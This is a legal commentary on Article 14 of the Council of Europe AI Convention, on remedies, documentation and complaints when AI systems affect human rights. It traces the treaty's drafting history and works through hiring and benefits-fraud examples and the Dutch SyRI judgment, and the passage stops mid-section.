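# Article 14 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: Remedies for Human Rights Violations Involving AI

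## What Article 14 says and how it was drafted

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) requires states to make remedies available when activities involving AI systems violate human rights. A remedy is a procedure, before a court or another body, that can put right a violation of a person's rights. States must also ensure that certain systems are documented, that affected people get enough information to contest decisions, and that they can complain to an authority. The Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is not yet in force.

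The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though every EU country is a member, and it works mainly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, under which individuals can bring cases against states in the European Court of Human Rights. The AI Convention is meant to have a wider membership. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, as did the European Union.

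The Convention is, by its title, a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as law-making treaties that establish a two-step regulatory process, in which states first agree on general rules and later instruments supply the detail. The Convention's preamble leaves room for "further instruments to address specific issues" (Council of Europe, 2024), but none exists yet.

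A state that signs the Convention becomes a signatory, which shows that it intends to join. It becomes a Party, bound by the treaty's obligations, only once it has ratified the text, usually with its parliament's approval, and the Convention has entered into force. The duties in Article 14 apply to "each Party".

Alongside the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report that comments on the provisions one by one. The report opens with a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, although it "may facilitate the understanding" of it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) traces such reports to a compromise of 1965. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly had asked governments to publish the preparatory papers of Council of Europe treaties. The governments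 refused, but offered a commentary that would help people apply a treaty without revealing what any delegation had argued.

Stoyanova sees two ways to use such a report under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for interpreting treaties. A court can consider the report from the start as part of the treaty's context, or use it as a supplementary means of interpretation to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. In either case, the report cannot add a duty that the treaty lacks.

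### The text of Article 14

The main duty is in paragraph 1, which requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures" that make "accessible and effective remedies" available for human rights violations resulting from "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The lifecycle runs from design to retirement, so a violation may result from collecting training data as well as from using the finished system. A Party has this duty only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and the measures must be "consistent with its domestic legal system". The terms "violations" and "effective" come from older human rights treaties, and their meaning in those treaties determines when a Party must provide a remedy.

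The phrase "adopt or maintain" gives states wide latitude. The explanatory report says that a Party may comply by applying its existing laws, and that the drafters did not intend "to create new human rights or human rights obligations". A country whose courts already give effective relief for every kind of AI-related violation could satisfy paragraph 1 without passing a new law.

Paragraph 2 is where most of the novelty lies, and the drafters themselves refer to "specific new obligations" when they comment on it. "With the aim of supporting paragraph 1", each Party must take measures that include the following:

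- (a) Documentation. This covers relevant information about AI systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights", and about their relevant usage. Someone must record the information and provide it to bodies with authority to see it. Affected persons receive it only "where appropriate and applicable".
- (b) Sufficiency. The information must be enough for affected persons to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system". Where "relevant and appropriate", it must also let them contest "the use of the system itself".
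- (c) Complaint. Persons concerned must have "an effective possibility" to lodge a complaint with "competent authorities".

Suppose a city office uses a system that scores benefit claims for fraud risk, and an official stops a woman's payments because of her score. Point (a) calls for records of the system and of how the office used it. Point (b) calls for the information she receives to be enough for her to argue that the decision was wrong or, in some cases, that the office should not be using the system. Point (c) calls for an authority to which she can complain. All this applies only if her case meets the thresholds set by the words "significantly" and "substantially", which the drafters leave each Party to interpret.

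The French text has equal authority, and its point (c) is arguably stronger. It gives people the possibility to *former un recours*, where the English text uses "complaint". *Recours* is also the French title of Article 14 and part of its term for remedies. The word suggests a challenge that somebody has to rule on, while a "complaint" might be no more than a letter to an ombudsman.

### How Article 15 differs

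Article 15, in the same chapter, is easy to confuse with Article 14. Where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", Article 15(1) requires that affected persons have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with the international and domestic law that already applies. The woman in the example would rely on Article 14 to have a violation put right. She could invoke the guarantees in Article 15(1), which concern the fairness of the procedure around the system, without first showing that anyone had violated her rights.

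The second paragraph requires parties to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people interacting with an AI system are notified that they are not dealing with a human. The drafters give chatbots on government websites as a likely case. They exclude situations where the use of AI is obvious, or where notice would defeat the purpose, as in some police work. Stoyanova objects that "seek to ensure" is weaker than "ensure", and that people who do not know a machine was involved cannot challenge it. The paragraph also may not cover someone who deals only with a human official, because she may never interact with the software that scored her file. She would have to rely on Article 14(2)(a), which requires notice only "where appropriate and applicable".

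### From the drafts of 2023 to the final text

The Council of Europe's intergovernmental Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the Convention. Three drafts from 2023 show how the remedies chapter reached its present form.

| | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a remedy | "any unlawful harm or damage" to human rights | "violations" of human rights | both ideas, as rival wordings | "violations" of human rights |
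| Where to turn | "effective redress mechanisms" | no separate clause | a complaint clause, in brackets | complaint to "competent authorities" |
| Human review | a right | general guarantees instead | a mention in the opening words of Article 15 | absent from the treaty |
| Dealing with a machine | right to know; option of a human where appropriate | the same, unless the machine is obvious | notice only | notice only |

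The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January, gave individuals the most extensive rights of these texts. Its Article 19 provided for redress for "any unlawful harm or damage" to human rights. Article 20 added "a right to human review" of decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, if they affected human rights. Under Article 21, states could restrict these rights only by law, and only where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society".

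Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) dropped much of this. It provided remedies for "violations" and replaced the reference to human review with the phrase "procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". It had no separate clause on complaints or redress mechanisms. It kept people's right to know that they were dealing with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead.

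By 18 December the negotiators had completed a second reading, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) printed their unresolved alternatives in square brackets. One choice was between "violations of human rights" and "unlawful harm or damage to the rights of individuals and legal persons", so the broader wording of January still had supporters. The complaint clause first appeared in this draft, entirely in brackets, and referred to the national oversight mechanism that each Party must have. Article 15 now opened by "recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]", which acknowledged the idea without granting a right, and the draft no longer included the option of a human.

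In the final text, the negotiators chose "violations", kept the complaint clause and deleted the opening words about human review. Some had wanted the documentation requirement to cover systems with "the potential to interfere with" human rights, and others only those "significantly affecting" them. They combined the two phrases into "the potential to significantly affect".

Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report still mentions human review. It states that where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review by humans before or after the decision. This is only an example, and the report is not binding. Article 15(1) requires a Party whose law already grants human review to keep it available and effective, but the Convention does not expressly require other Parties to create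 it.

Some of the changes favoured the individual. The January draft referred to "effective redress mechanisms" without naming a body or procedure, whereas the final text lets people complain to an authority. The final text also requires information about the system, where the January draft required only records of its usage. Remedies must now be "accessible". The July and December drafts required the information for affected persons to be "sufficient and proportionate", but the final text drops "proportionate", which could have justified telling people less.

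Even the change to "violations" has some merit. Global Partners Digital (2023), an advocacy group that followed the negotiations as an observer, had pointed out in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* that the January text did not mention the established right to an effective remedy. The final wording uses the vocabulary of that right and so draws on decades of case law, but it leaves out harms that fall short of a violation.

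### Lower protection and closed doors

Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that the negotiators reduced the concrete level of protection. The early versions defined an "artificial intelligence subject", roughly a person whose rights are affected by the use of an AI system, and gave such people specific entitlements. The July draft dropped the definition and the right to human review. It kept the right to know that one is dealing with a machine, which Global Partners Digital had singled out for praise in April 2023. By December, the negotiators had replaced that right with a duty on states to ensure that people are notified.

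The drafts support this account of the wording, but the January text is a high baseline because the committee's chair had prepared it with the secretariat as a starting point, and states had not agreed to it. The July versions of the remedies articles were also the chair's proposals, which the committee had yet to discuss. Stronger language did not survive negotiation, but the record does not show states withdrawing a protection they had once accepted. Not every observer saw the outcome as a defeat. Global Partners Digital (2024), in *The world's first treaty on AI*, said it was "cautiously optimistic" and welcomed the remedies chapter. Its main complaints concerned the private sector, national security, the lack of red lines, and missing provisions on labour, health and the environment.

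The case for a less detailed treaty predates all these drafts. In December 2020 an earlier Council of Europe committee adopted a feasibility study. According to Stoyanova's summary, the study preferred a framework convention because detailed legal duties for AI could be premature, more states would be willing to bind themselves to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* describes one alternative, a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that would set out new rights or adapt existing ones. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later accepted that the need to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions had produced "very general and abstract provisions".

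These reasons explain the Convention's general style better than they explain the loss of human review. Prematurity is a weak explanation for that loss, since European data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions. A November 2020 Council of Europe draft of the feasibility study also listed a right to contest AI decisions and "demand that such decision be reviewed by a person". The wish to attract more states is a more plausible explanation, because a specific right is harder to fit into many legal systems than a promise of guarantees under existing law.

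Nobody outside the negotiations can verify that explanation. The public documents from the committee's ten plenary sessions do not show what individual states wanted, and a drafting group met informally from June to December 2023 to work on unresolved points. Stoyanova reports a complaint that involving countries such as the United States weakened the safeguards and led to civil society being excluded from the drafting, but she adds that any one state's influence is hard to document. The Council of Europe counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers. Both accounts can be true, since observers could speak in plenary while states settled the wording elsewhere. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality by arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers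 in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not open to the public.

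## When a remedy is owed and what makes it effective

Article 14(1) depends on the terms "violations", "effective" and "accessible", which come from older treaties. The Council of Europe's explanatory report links them to the European Convention on Human Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a United Nations treaty of 1966. These treaties are relevant only "if and as applicable" to a Party, so two Parties can owe different remedies under Article 14(1).

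### What counts as a violation

A state violates a human right when it breaches its legal obligation to respect or protect that right. Stoyanova distinguishes a violation from an interference, which is harm to an interest that the right protects. An interference with privacy is a violation only if it has no basis in law or is not necessary and proportionate. If police scan the faces of everyone in a railway station to find a kidnapped child, they interfere with the privacy of thousands of travellers but may not be violating anyone's rights.

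The first draft of the treaty, from June 2022, would have required a legal basis for any use of AI in the public sector and a prior check that the use was necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova infers that the drafters then regarded all such use as an interference with human rights. The final text covers systems with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, which leaves open whether a given use does so.

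Article 9 of the Convention covers more than Article 14(1). It requires Parties to ensure accountability for "adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law". According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the standards behind that phrase "include the notion" of a violation, so a violation is one kind of adverse impact. A flood of AI-generated false stories before an election could damage public debate without violating any particular voter's rights. Article 9 would require accountability for that damage, but voters would have no remedy under Article 14(1). The two articles differ less on human rights impacts, because the commentary ties "adverse impacts" on human rights mainly to states' existing obligations.

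### An arguable claim is enough

Read literally, the words "for violations" would limit remedies to people who had already proved a violation. That would be circular, since people usually need a remedy to establish a violation. Article 13 of the European Convention has the same difficulty, because it guarantees an effective remedy to everyone whose rights "are violated".

The European Court of Human Rights has long required only an arguable claim, rather than proof of a violation, for a remedy to be owed. The Court's *Guide on Article 13 of the Convention* (2025) lists "an arguable claim" first among the general principles. In a case about freedom of assembly, the Court repeated that Article 13 guarantees a remedy for grievances "which can be regarded as arguable", citing its earlier judgment in *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria*. A remedy can be effective even if the person who uses it loses.

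Judges of the European Court of Human Rights do not fully agree on how far "arguable" differs from "proven". In *Murdalovy v. Russia*, a majority found no violation of the ban on torture and ill-treatment on one complaint, and concluded that there was no arguable claim either. The dissenting judges called this reasoning "too straightforward". The dispute matters less at national level, where nobody yet knows how the case will end, so a state has to keep a remedy open for everyone with a plausible grievance, including those who turn out to be wrong.

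This test should also apply to Article 14(1) for European states, because the drafters took their vocabulary from Article 13 and the paragraph requires whatever remedies a Party's international obligations require. A man flagged by a fraud-detection system would need to show a serious case that the authorities had infringed his rights, but he would not have to prove it until the proceedings.

### Effective and accessible

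According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, an effective remedy must be "capable of directly remedying the impugned situations". An accessible remedy must be available with enough procedural safeguards to make it meaningful for the person concerned. In its *General Comment No. 31*, the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also requires "accessible and effective remedies" and stresses the need for suitable judicial and administrative mechanisms.

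If an agency cuts off a family's housing benefit because of a faulty score, a body offers an effective remedy if it can restore the payments, but not if it can only advise the agency to improve its software. The remedy might still be inaccessible if the appeal deadline passes before the family learns the reasons for the decision.

Restoring one family's payments corrects their situation, but the same model may go on to produce wrong decisions about thousands of others, a common problem with automated systems. The explanatory report does not settle whether the "impugned situation" is the single decision or the continued use of the model. That depends on what the person is complaining about.

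The words "accessible" and "effective" do not guarantee access to a court either. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, examined the draft treaty in April 2024. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), acknowledged that Article 13 of the European Convention does not strictly require a judicial authority, but noted that other provisions, such as the right to a fair trial, sometimes do. She proposed mentioning "judicial authorities" or "judicial review" in Article 14 or its commentary, but neither phrase appears in either text.

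### The two limiting phrases

Paragraph 1 requires a state to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". What a state owes therefore depends on its other treaties and varies from state to state.

- A European state must offer a remedy before a national authority for every arguable claim under the European Convention. Someone who gets none can take the state to Strasbourg.
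- Uruguay has ratified the American Convention, whose Article 25 promises recourse to "a competent court or tribunal". In this respect Uruguay owes more than Article 13 demands of a European state, since an ombudsman alone would not do.
- Japan and the United States have ratified the Covenant, which requires an effective remedy but lets administrative as well as judicial authorities decide claims. Neither state belongs to the European or American Convention, and neither allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The United States has also declared that the Covenant's main provisions are not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts.

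All four are formally required to provide effective remedies. They differ more in who can hold them to that duty, and Article 14 does not reduce this difference.

The other phrase, "consistent with its domestic legal system", could weaken Article 14 more. It could mean only that each Party may choose the form of a remedy, such as a tribunal or an administrative appeal, but it could also let a Party refuse a remedy because its law does not provide for it. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the negotiations whose statement Ævarsdóttir reproduces, objected that the treaty's frequent references to domestic law conflict with the task of setting common international standards.

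The drafters say that such references do not exempt a Party from its obligations under international law. The Council of Europe's commentary on Article 21 goes further and limits the references to cases where domestic law protects people better than international law does. That reading fits Article 14(1) poorly, because "consistent with" does not naturally mean "more generous than". Still, the modest reading gives the phrase a sensible purpose and agrees with the drafters' stated intention. Ævarsdóttir accepted that international obligations would be the minimum if states applied the commentary coherently, but still thought the wording could undermine legal certainty.

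### Does paragraph 1 add a new duty?

There is a good argument that it does not:

1. Paragraph 1 requires remedies only where a Party's international obligations already require them.
2. Those obligations do not depend on technology. An unlawful refusal of asylum is the same violation whether an official or a model made the mistake.
3. A Party may "maintain" its existing measures instead of adopting new ones.
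4. A Party that honours its existing obligations therefore complies with paragraph 1 already, and a Party that neglects them is already in breach of another rule.

The drafters said they did not mean to create new human rights obligations, which supports this conclusion. The US State Department took a similar view of the treaty as a whole, calling it a "powerful affirmation of the relevance of existing human rights obligations" (quoted in Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

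The argument holds for the right to a remedy. But the Convention adds two tasks to the existing duty to provide one, both of which a government could have ignored before. The Council of Europe's explanatory report interprets Article 4 as requiring Parties to "take stock" of their existing mechanisms and ensure that these can cope with AI. Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years on how it is applying the treaty to public authorities and addressing private-sector risks.

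The argument fails for paragraph 2. Its duties on documentation, information and complaints do not repeat the words "to the extent remedies are required". The documentation duty covers systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights", so it applies before anyone has suffered a violation. The drafters' phrase "specific new obligations" in paragraph 101 of the explanatory report also supports this reading. The phrase would be weak evidence alone, because it appears in passing in a sentence about systems not subject to those obligations, but it matches the text of the treaty.

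The Convention most likely gives states new tasks in support of existing rights. This would reconcile paragraph 101 with the denial of new human rights obligations, which it may seem to contradict. According to the passage containing that denial, the treaty also sets out "various legally binding obligations" to make existing obligations work in practice.

Under Article 21, nothing in the Convention limits rights guaranteed by national law or other international agreements, though the article adds no rights of its own. This partly answers Stoyanova's objection that the word "significantly" divides human rights harms into two tiers, although human rights law also requires remedies for minor interferences. A person who suffers a minor violation may not benefit from the new information duties but is still owed a remedy, because Article 14(1) has no such threshold. Article 22 allows a Party to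 grant wider protection but does not require it.

### A rejected job applicant

A hypothetical private warehouse company uses an AI tool to rank job applications. The tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history. It rejects a woman who spent four years raising children, and no human reads her application. The Council of Europe's explanatory report names staff recruitment among the uses whose adverse impacts could become human rights violations, so her rejection may be one.

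The rejection alone is not a violation, since she has no human right to that particular job. Her better argument is discrimination, because mothers are more likely than fathers to have such gaps. The UN Human Rights Committee calls non-discrimination a "basic and general principle" of human rights protection. But human rights treaties bind states, so the company cannot itself breach the Covenant, though it may have broken national equality law.

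According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state may violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if it does too little to stop private persons from causing harm, or to investigate, penalise and repair the harm afterwards. The harm alone does not prove such a failure. Stoyanova explains that whether the state is responsible depends on what it knew or should have known, whether it could have reduced the risk, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act.

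If her country has an equality law that covers automated hiring, and a tribunal that can hear her case and award compensation, she has her remedy and the state has probably done its part. If no law covers this kind of discrimination, or the tribunal expects her to prove how a secret ranking model works, she has an arguable claim against the state. The violation would then largely be the lack of a proper remedy.

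In Europe she faces a further obstacle, because the European Convention on Human Rights' own Article 14 bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of that treaty's other rights. She would have to link her rejection to one of them, such as respect for private life, unless her state has accepted the general ban on discrimination in Protocol No. 12. Stoyanova found in 2025 that the Strasbourg court had not yet decided any case about harm from AI systems. The closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition, so the outcome of her case is hard to predict.

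Even a clear violation may fall outside Article 14 of the AI Convention, because Article 3 limits the treaty's scope. Small changes to the example change whether Article 14 applies.

| Who uses the hiring tool | Rule | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry hiring clerks | Article 3(1)(a), public authorities | Yes |
| A private agency screening applicants for the ministry | Article 3(1)(a), acting on its behalf | Yes |
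| A private company, in a state that applies Chapters II to VI to private actors | Article 3(1)(b) | Yes |
| A private company, in a state that takes "other appropriate measures" | Article 3(1)(b) | Not directly |
| An intelligence service vetting agents | Article 3(2), national security | Only if the state chooses |
| An army selecting soldiers for combat | Article 3(4), national defence | No |

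The warehouse company is a private actor, so it falls under Article 3(1)(b), which requires every Party to "address risks and impacts" from such actors and to declare how it will do so. Article 14 is in Chapter IV, so the applicant can benefit from it if her state has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Otherwise she depends on the state's alternative measures, which according to the Council of Europe may include voluntary ones. The state may not use this choice to limit its existing human rights obligations, so she can still claim that it failed to protect her.

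Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because in either case the treaty binds only states and leaves them discretion over the means. The choice still matters in practice to the applicant, because only a state that has chosen Chapters II to VI must take measures under Article 14(2) to ensure that the tool is documented and that she has enough information to contest her rejection.

### Objections to the limits in Article 3

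The negotiations were confidential, so there is no public record of governments answering their critics one by one. The explanatory report comes closest to a collective reply.

The treatment of companies drew the most criticism. Ævarsdóttir described the system as "à la carte", and the draft opinion her committee adopted unanimously called it a "significant loophole". Many AI systems come from private firms, and European states already have duties to protect people from abuses by them. She would have accepted an opt-out for a minority of states if the treaty covered private actors by default. Instead, she reports, the drafting group introduced the declaration system at the very end, without meaningful discussion in the plenary.

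The states reply that every Party must address private-sector risks and only the means vary. They also expect Parties that choose other measures to change their approach as they regulate the private sector. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise. She called the reporting duty in Article 24 a form of compensation and urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to private actors.

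In March 2024, civil society groups wrote to the negotiators that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". An earlier letter to the US Secretary of State, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, argued that the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to "sacrifice safeguards". The critics wanted full coverage of companies to be the rule, and the final text gives them part of that. Each state decides for itself whether to adopt full coverage, so one government's reluctance does not prevent another from applying Article 14 to employers and banks.

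The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty in divergent ways. It also argued that covering only public authorities would contradict the treaty's purpose. The EU's delegation to the negotiations included representatives of the Supervisor. The drafters defended the generality as flexibility for diverse legal systems, thereby conceding that practice will diverge. Article 3(1)(b) avoids the outright exclusion of private actors that the Supervisor feared, but it still leaves protection uneven.

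The national security exemption met equally firm opposition. The network of national human rights institutions argued that security could justify restrictions on rights, as it can under the European Convention and the Covenant, but should not be grounds for excluding a whole field from the treaty. Ævarsdóttir proposed deleting the separate defence clause and letting Parties restrict the treaty's application only where "necessary" for security or defence. The final text keeps both exemptions.

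The drafters replied that other human rights treaties still apply to security work, including their tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The Council of Europe also states that the AI Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and covers dual-use systems to the extent that they serve purposes other than national security. On defence, the drafters relied on the Council's founding statute, which places defence outside its remit. Ævarsdóttir answered that military operations are still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, and that recent spyware cases show that the line between policing and national security can be blurred.

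As the reply says, the exemptions do not authorise violations, but they do remove what Article 14(2) would have added. A journalist whom an intelligence service wrongly flags as a threat can still seek a remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention. But the AI Convention does not require the state to have the flagging system documented or to give the journalist enough information to contest the decision.

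## Information sufficient to contest a decision, and the possibility of complaint

Article 14(2) addresses a practical obstacle to the remedies in paragraph 1. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, AI systems are complex and often opaque, and some of those involved have far more information about them than others. A person whose human rights are violated may never learn that an AI system played a part, or may know about the system but lack the facts needed to object. Paragraph 2 helps people who lack these facts more than people who never learn of the system.

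### Records and who receives them

The records under point (a) must cover both how developers built the system and how a particular office used it. The treaty does not list what the records must contain, but the drafters' commentary on Article 8, on transparency, gives examples that it links to Article 14: the origin of the data, the training methods, the system's known limitations, the assumptions behind its design and the steps taken to reduce risks.

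Point (a) also does not settle who must keep the records, which matters when an agency buys its software. The agency knows how its staff used the scores, but perhaps only the vendor knows how the model produces them. If so, a law that bound only the agency would leave the vendor's information out of the records.

National law decides which bodies may see the records. Those bodies could include data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions. Affected persons have a weaker claim, because the information must be "made available or communicated" to them only "where appropriate and applicable". An agency can communicate information by writing to someone, or make it available by keeping a register, which helps only people who know to look.

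Stoyanova objects that the article imposes no clear obligation to tell people that a system was used. She is right about the wording of point (a), but point (b) partly answers her objection. It requires measures to ensure that the information is sufficient for affected persons to contest certain decisions, and information that never reaches them cannot be sufficient. A Party therefore needs a good reason not to tell these people that a system was used. Her objection still holds where the use of a system leads to no decision that point (b) covers.

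### What counts as sufficient

According to the drafters, the information should be clear, meaningful and suited to the context, and should give the person "an effective ability to use the information" in proceedings about the decision. A two-page letter could meet this test even if a 300-page technical manual did not.

The commentary on Article 8 suggests that transparency in sensitive fields could take the form of a list of the factors a system considers. Such a list lets a claimant argue that a factor such as nationality has no place in the decision, but it helps her very little if her objection is that the data about her were wrong. If the system considers water consumption, for example, she needs to know what figure the agency held for her household before she can show that it came from a broken meter.

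A person who challenges the use of the system itself needs different evidence, such as error rates and the share of each group that the system flags, because one claimant's file cannot show whether the system flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants.

Stoyanova notes that Article 14 leaves open who decides when information is sufficient. In practice, the organisation that holds the information will decide first, under whatever rules the Party has adopted, and a court or authority may correct its decision later. The drafters usually defend flexibility on the ground that legal systems and uses of AI vary widely. That is a sound reason not to prescribe the contents of every notice, since a refused loan and a refused asylum claim require different notices, but it is a weaker reason for having no minimum at all. A duty to mention that an AI system was used, with exceptions for cases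 such as covert investigations, would fit most legal systems.

### The two thresholds

Point (a) sets a threshold for systems, "the potential to significantly affect human rights", while point (b) sets one for decisions, "made or substantially informed". A system can therefore meet the first threshold while a particular decision fails the second. For example, a tool that ranks asylum applications by credibility plainly could affect human rights significantly, but if an officer refuses an application without opening the ranking, the tool has not informed that refusal.

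Under paragraph 101 of the explanatory report, each Party examines whether a system has a significant effect, in view of the circumstances and the Party's existing human rights law. Paragraph 102 lets each Party define "substantially informed", as long as the definition is consistent with the human rights law that applies to that Party. Two Parties using the same software could therefore differ on which decisions it substantially informed. One might include every decision in which the official saw a score, and the other only those in which the score was decisive.

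The Council of Europe's French version adds to the room for disagreement because it renders "substantially informed" as *fondées en grande partie*, "based in large part". A score could substantially inform a decision and still be a minor part of its basis. When two authentic texts differ, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. The purpose here is full consistency with human rights, which favours the wider English wording, but a government that wanted a narrow definition could cite the French.

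There is a good case for thresholds, because without them an official who used an AI spelling checker to draft a refusal letter would trigger the duty to inform. Article 1(2) also requires measures to be graduated according to the severity and probability of harm. But an affected person may need the records to show that a score shaped her case, and point (b) ensures she gets sufficient information only if it did. A Party can avoid this circular problem by requiring the agency to prove that the score did not shape the decision, but Article 14 does not oblige it to.

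### Grounds for withholding information

The exceptions come from the explanatory report and are not listed in Article 14(2). Their only possible basis in the treaty itself is flexible wording such as "relevant" and "appropriate".

One limit is technical. The drafters accept that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular output, so transparency is "a question of degree". This excuses an agency that cannot explain its model's inner workings, but not one that withholds the input data, the score or how its staff used the score, all of which it can record. The 2020 feasibility study, which Stoyanova quotes, proposed that when nobody can explain an output, the system should at least be open to audit.

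The commentary on Article 8 lists trade secrets among the interests that Parties must balance against disclosure, along with privacy, national security and the rights of third parties. The commentary on Article 14 mentions only public order, security and "other important public interests", as far as human rights treaties allow. A vendor's wish to hide its ranking method from competitors is not obviously a public interest, so trade secrets look like a weaker ground for refusing disclosure under Article 14. Point (a) also suggests a compromise: an authorised body sees the whole file, and the affected person receives what she needs for her case.

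Disclosure can raise security and public order concerns because it may help people game the system. If a tax office publishes the signs of fraud it looks for, fraudsters can avoid them. This argument is stronger against disclosing exact weights and cut-off points than against telling a claimant, after an investigation has ended, which facts about her raised suspicion.

### A benefits agency with 10,000 claims

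In a hypothetical case, a public benefits agency runs 10,000 claims through a system that scores them for fraud risk. The system flags 200. A caseworker reviews these, confirms 190 as fraudulent and stops the payments, and clears the other 10.

| Step | People | Documentation, point (a) | Information to contest, point (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system scores every claim | 10,000 | Applies, since a wrong score can cost someone her income | At most for a challenge to the use of the system itself |
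| The system flags claims for investigation | 200 | Applies | Disputed |
| The caseworker stops payments | 190 | Applies, including to the role of the score | Applies if the score "substantially informed" the decision |
| The caseworker clears the claimant | 10 | Applies | Little left to contest, unless payments stopped in the meantime |

Point (b) covers decisions that a system informed as well as those it made, so the agency would not settle the question by arguing that a human made all 190 decisions. The 95 per cent confirmation rate does not settle it either, because the model may be very accurate or the caseworker may be approving whatever it flags, a habit that the explanatory report describes as automation bias.

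The agency could test how much the scores affected the decisions by giving the same 200 files to other caseworkers without the scores. If they stopped payments in about the same 190 cases, the score did little more than select the files. If they stopped only 60, about 130 decisions probably depended on it. Records of such a test would help a court far more than a statement that a human was involved.

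The flag itself is the hardest case, because it only opens an investigation and the Convention does not define "decision". The agency could call the flag a preparatory step, which the claimant can challenge later if her payments stop. She could reply that somebody decided to investigate her, that the flag was the only reason, and that an investigation intrudes on her private life whatever its result. Her argument is stronger if investigators question neighbours or suspend payments than if a clerk checks one figure and closes the file. The agency could address part of its concern by informing her once notice no longer endangers the investigation.

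### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) tested similar arguments before the Convention existed. SyRI was a government system that linked records from different agencies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing data. If someone's score on a set of risk indicators passed a cut-off, officials could submit a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating.

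The Hague District Court, in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling aim, but the state had kept the model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, arguing that citizens would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. A human check for false positives did not solve this, because the method of final selection was also secret.

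The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty followed. Officials could keep the report for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. This supports the claimant in the invented example on the question of flags, but only by analogy, because the court was applying Article 8 and expressly left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. Human Rights Watch (2020) stressed that the secrecy made it very hard for people under suspicion to challenge the government's decision to investigate them.

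SyRI also shows how little a state could do and still claim that information was "made available". The government announced each project in its official gazette but had no legal duty to notify people individually, though they could ask whether the register held a risk report on them. A state could present this as compliance with point (a) but would struggle with point (b), because a person who found her name in the register would still not know which indicators had led to the report.

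The state also described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The AI Convention covers systems that infer how to generate outputs, which its drafters contrasted with traditional software that follows rules written solely by people. If the state's description was accurate, SyRI might fall outside the treaty. The court could not verify the description because the state would not disclose the model. Secrecy can therefore prevent a person from showing that Article 14 applies to her.

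The court left room for "further legal safeguards to compensate" for secrecy instead of requiring full publication, and it criticised the lack of comprehensive prior review by an independent third party. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal. The ruling comes from a national court of first instance and does not bind other countries, but it gives European states an example of how a court has applied the human rights law with which their definition of "substantially informed" must be consistent.

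### Which authorities are competent

Point (c), on complaints, contains neither threshold. The English commentary suggests that systems without a significant effect are exempt from all the "specific new obligations in this Article". The French version, the Council of Europe's *Rapport explicatif* (2024), exempts them only from "the relevant provisions", so one could argue that point (c) applies to any system within the treaty's scope.

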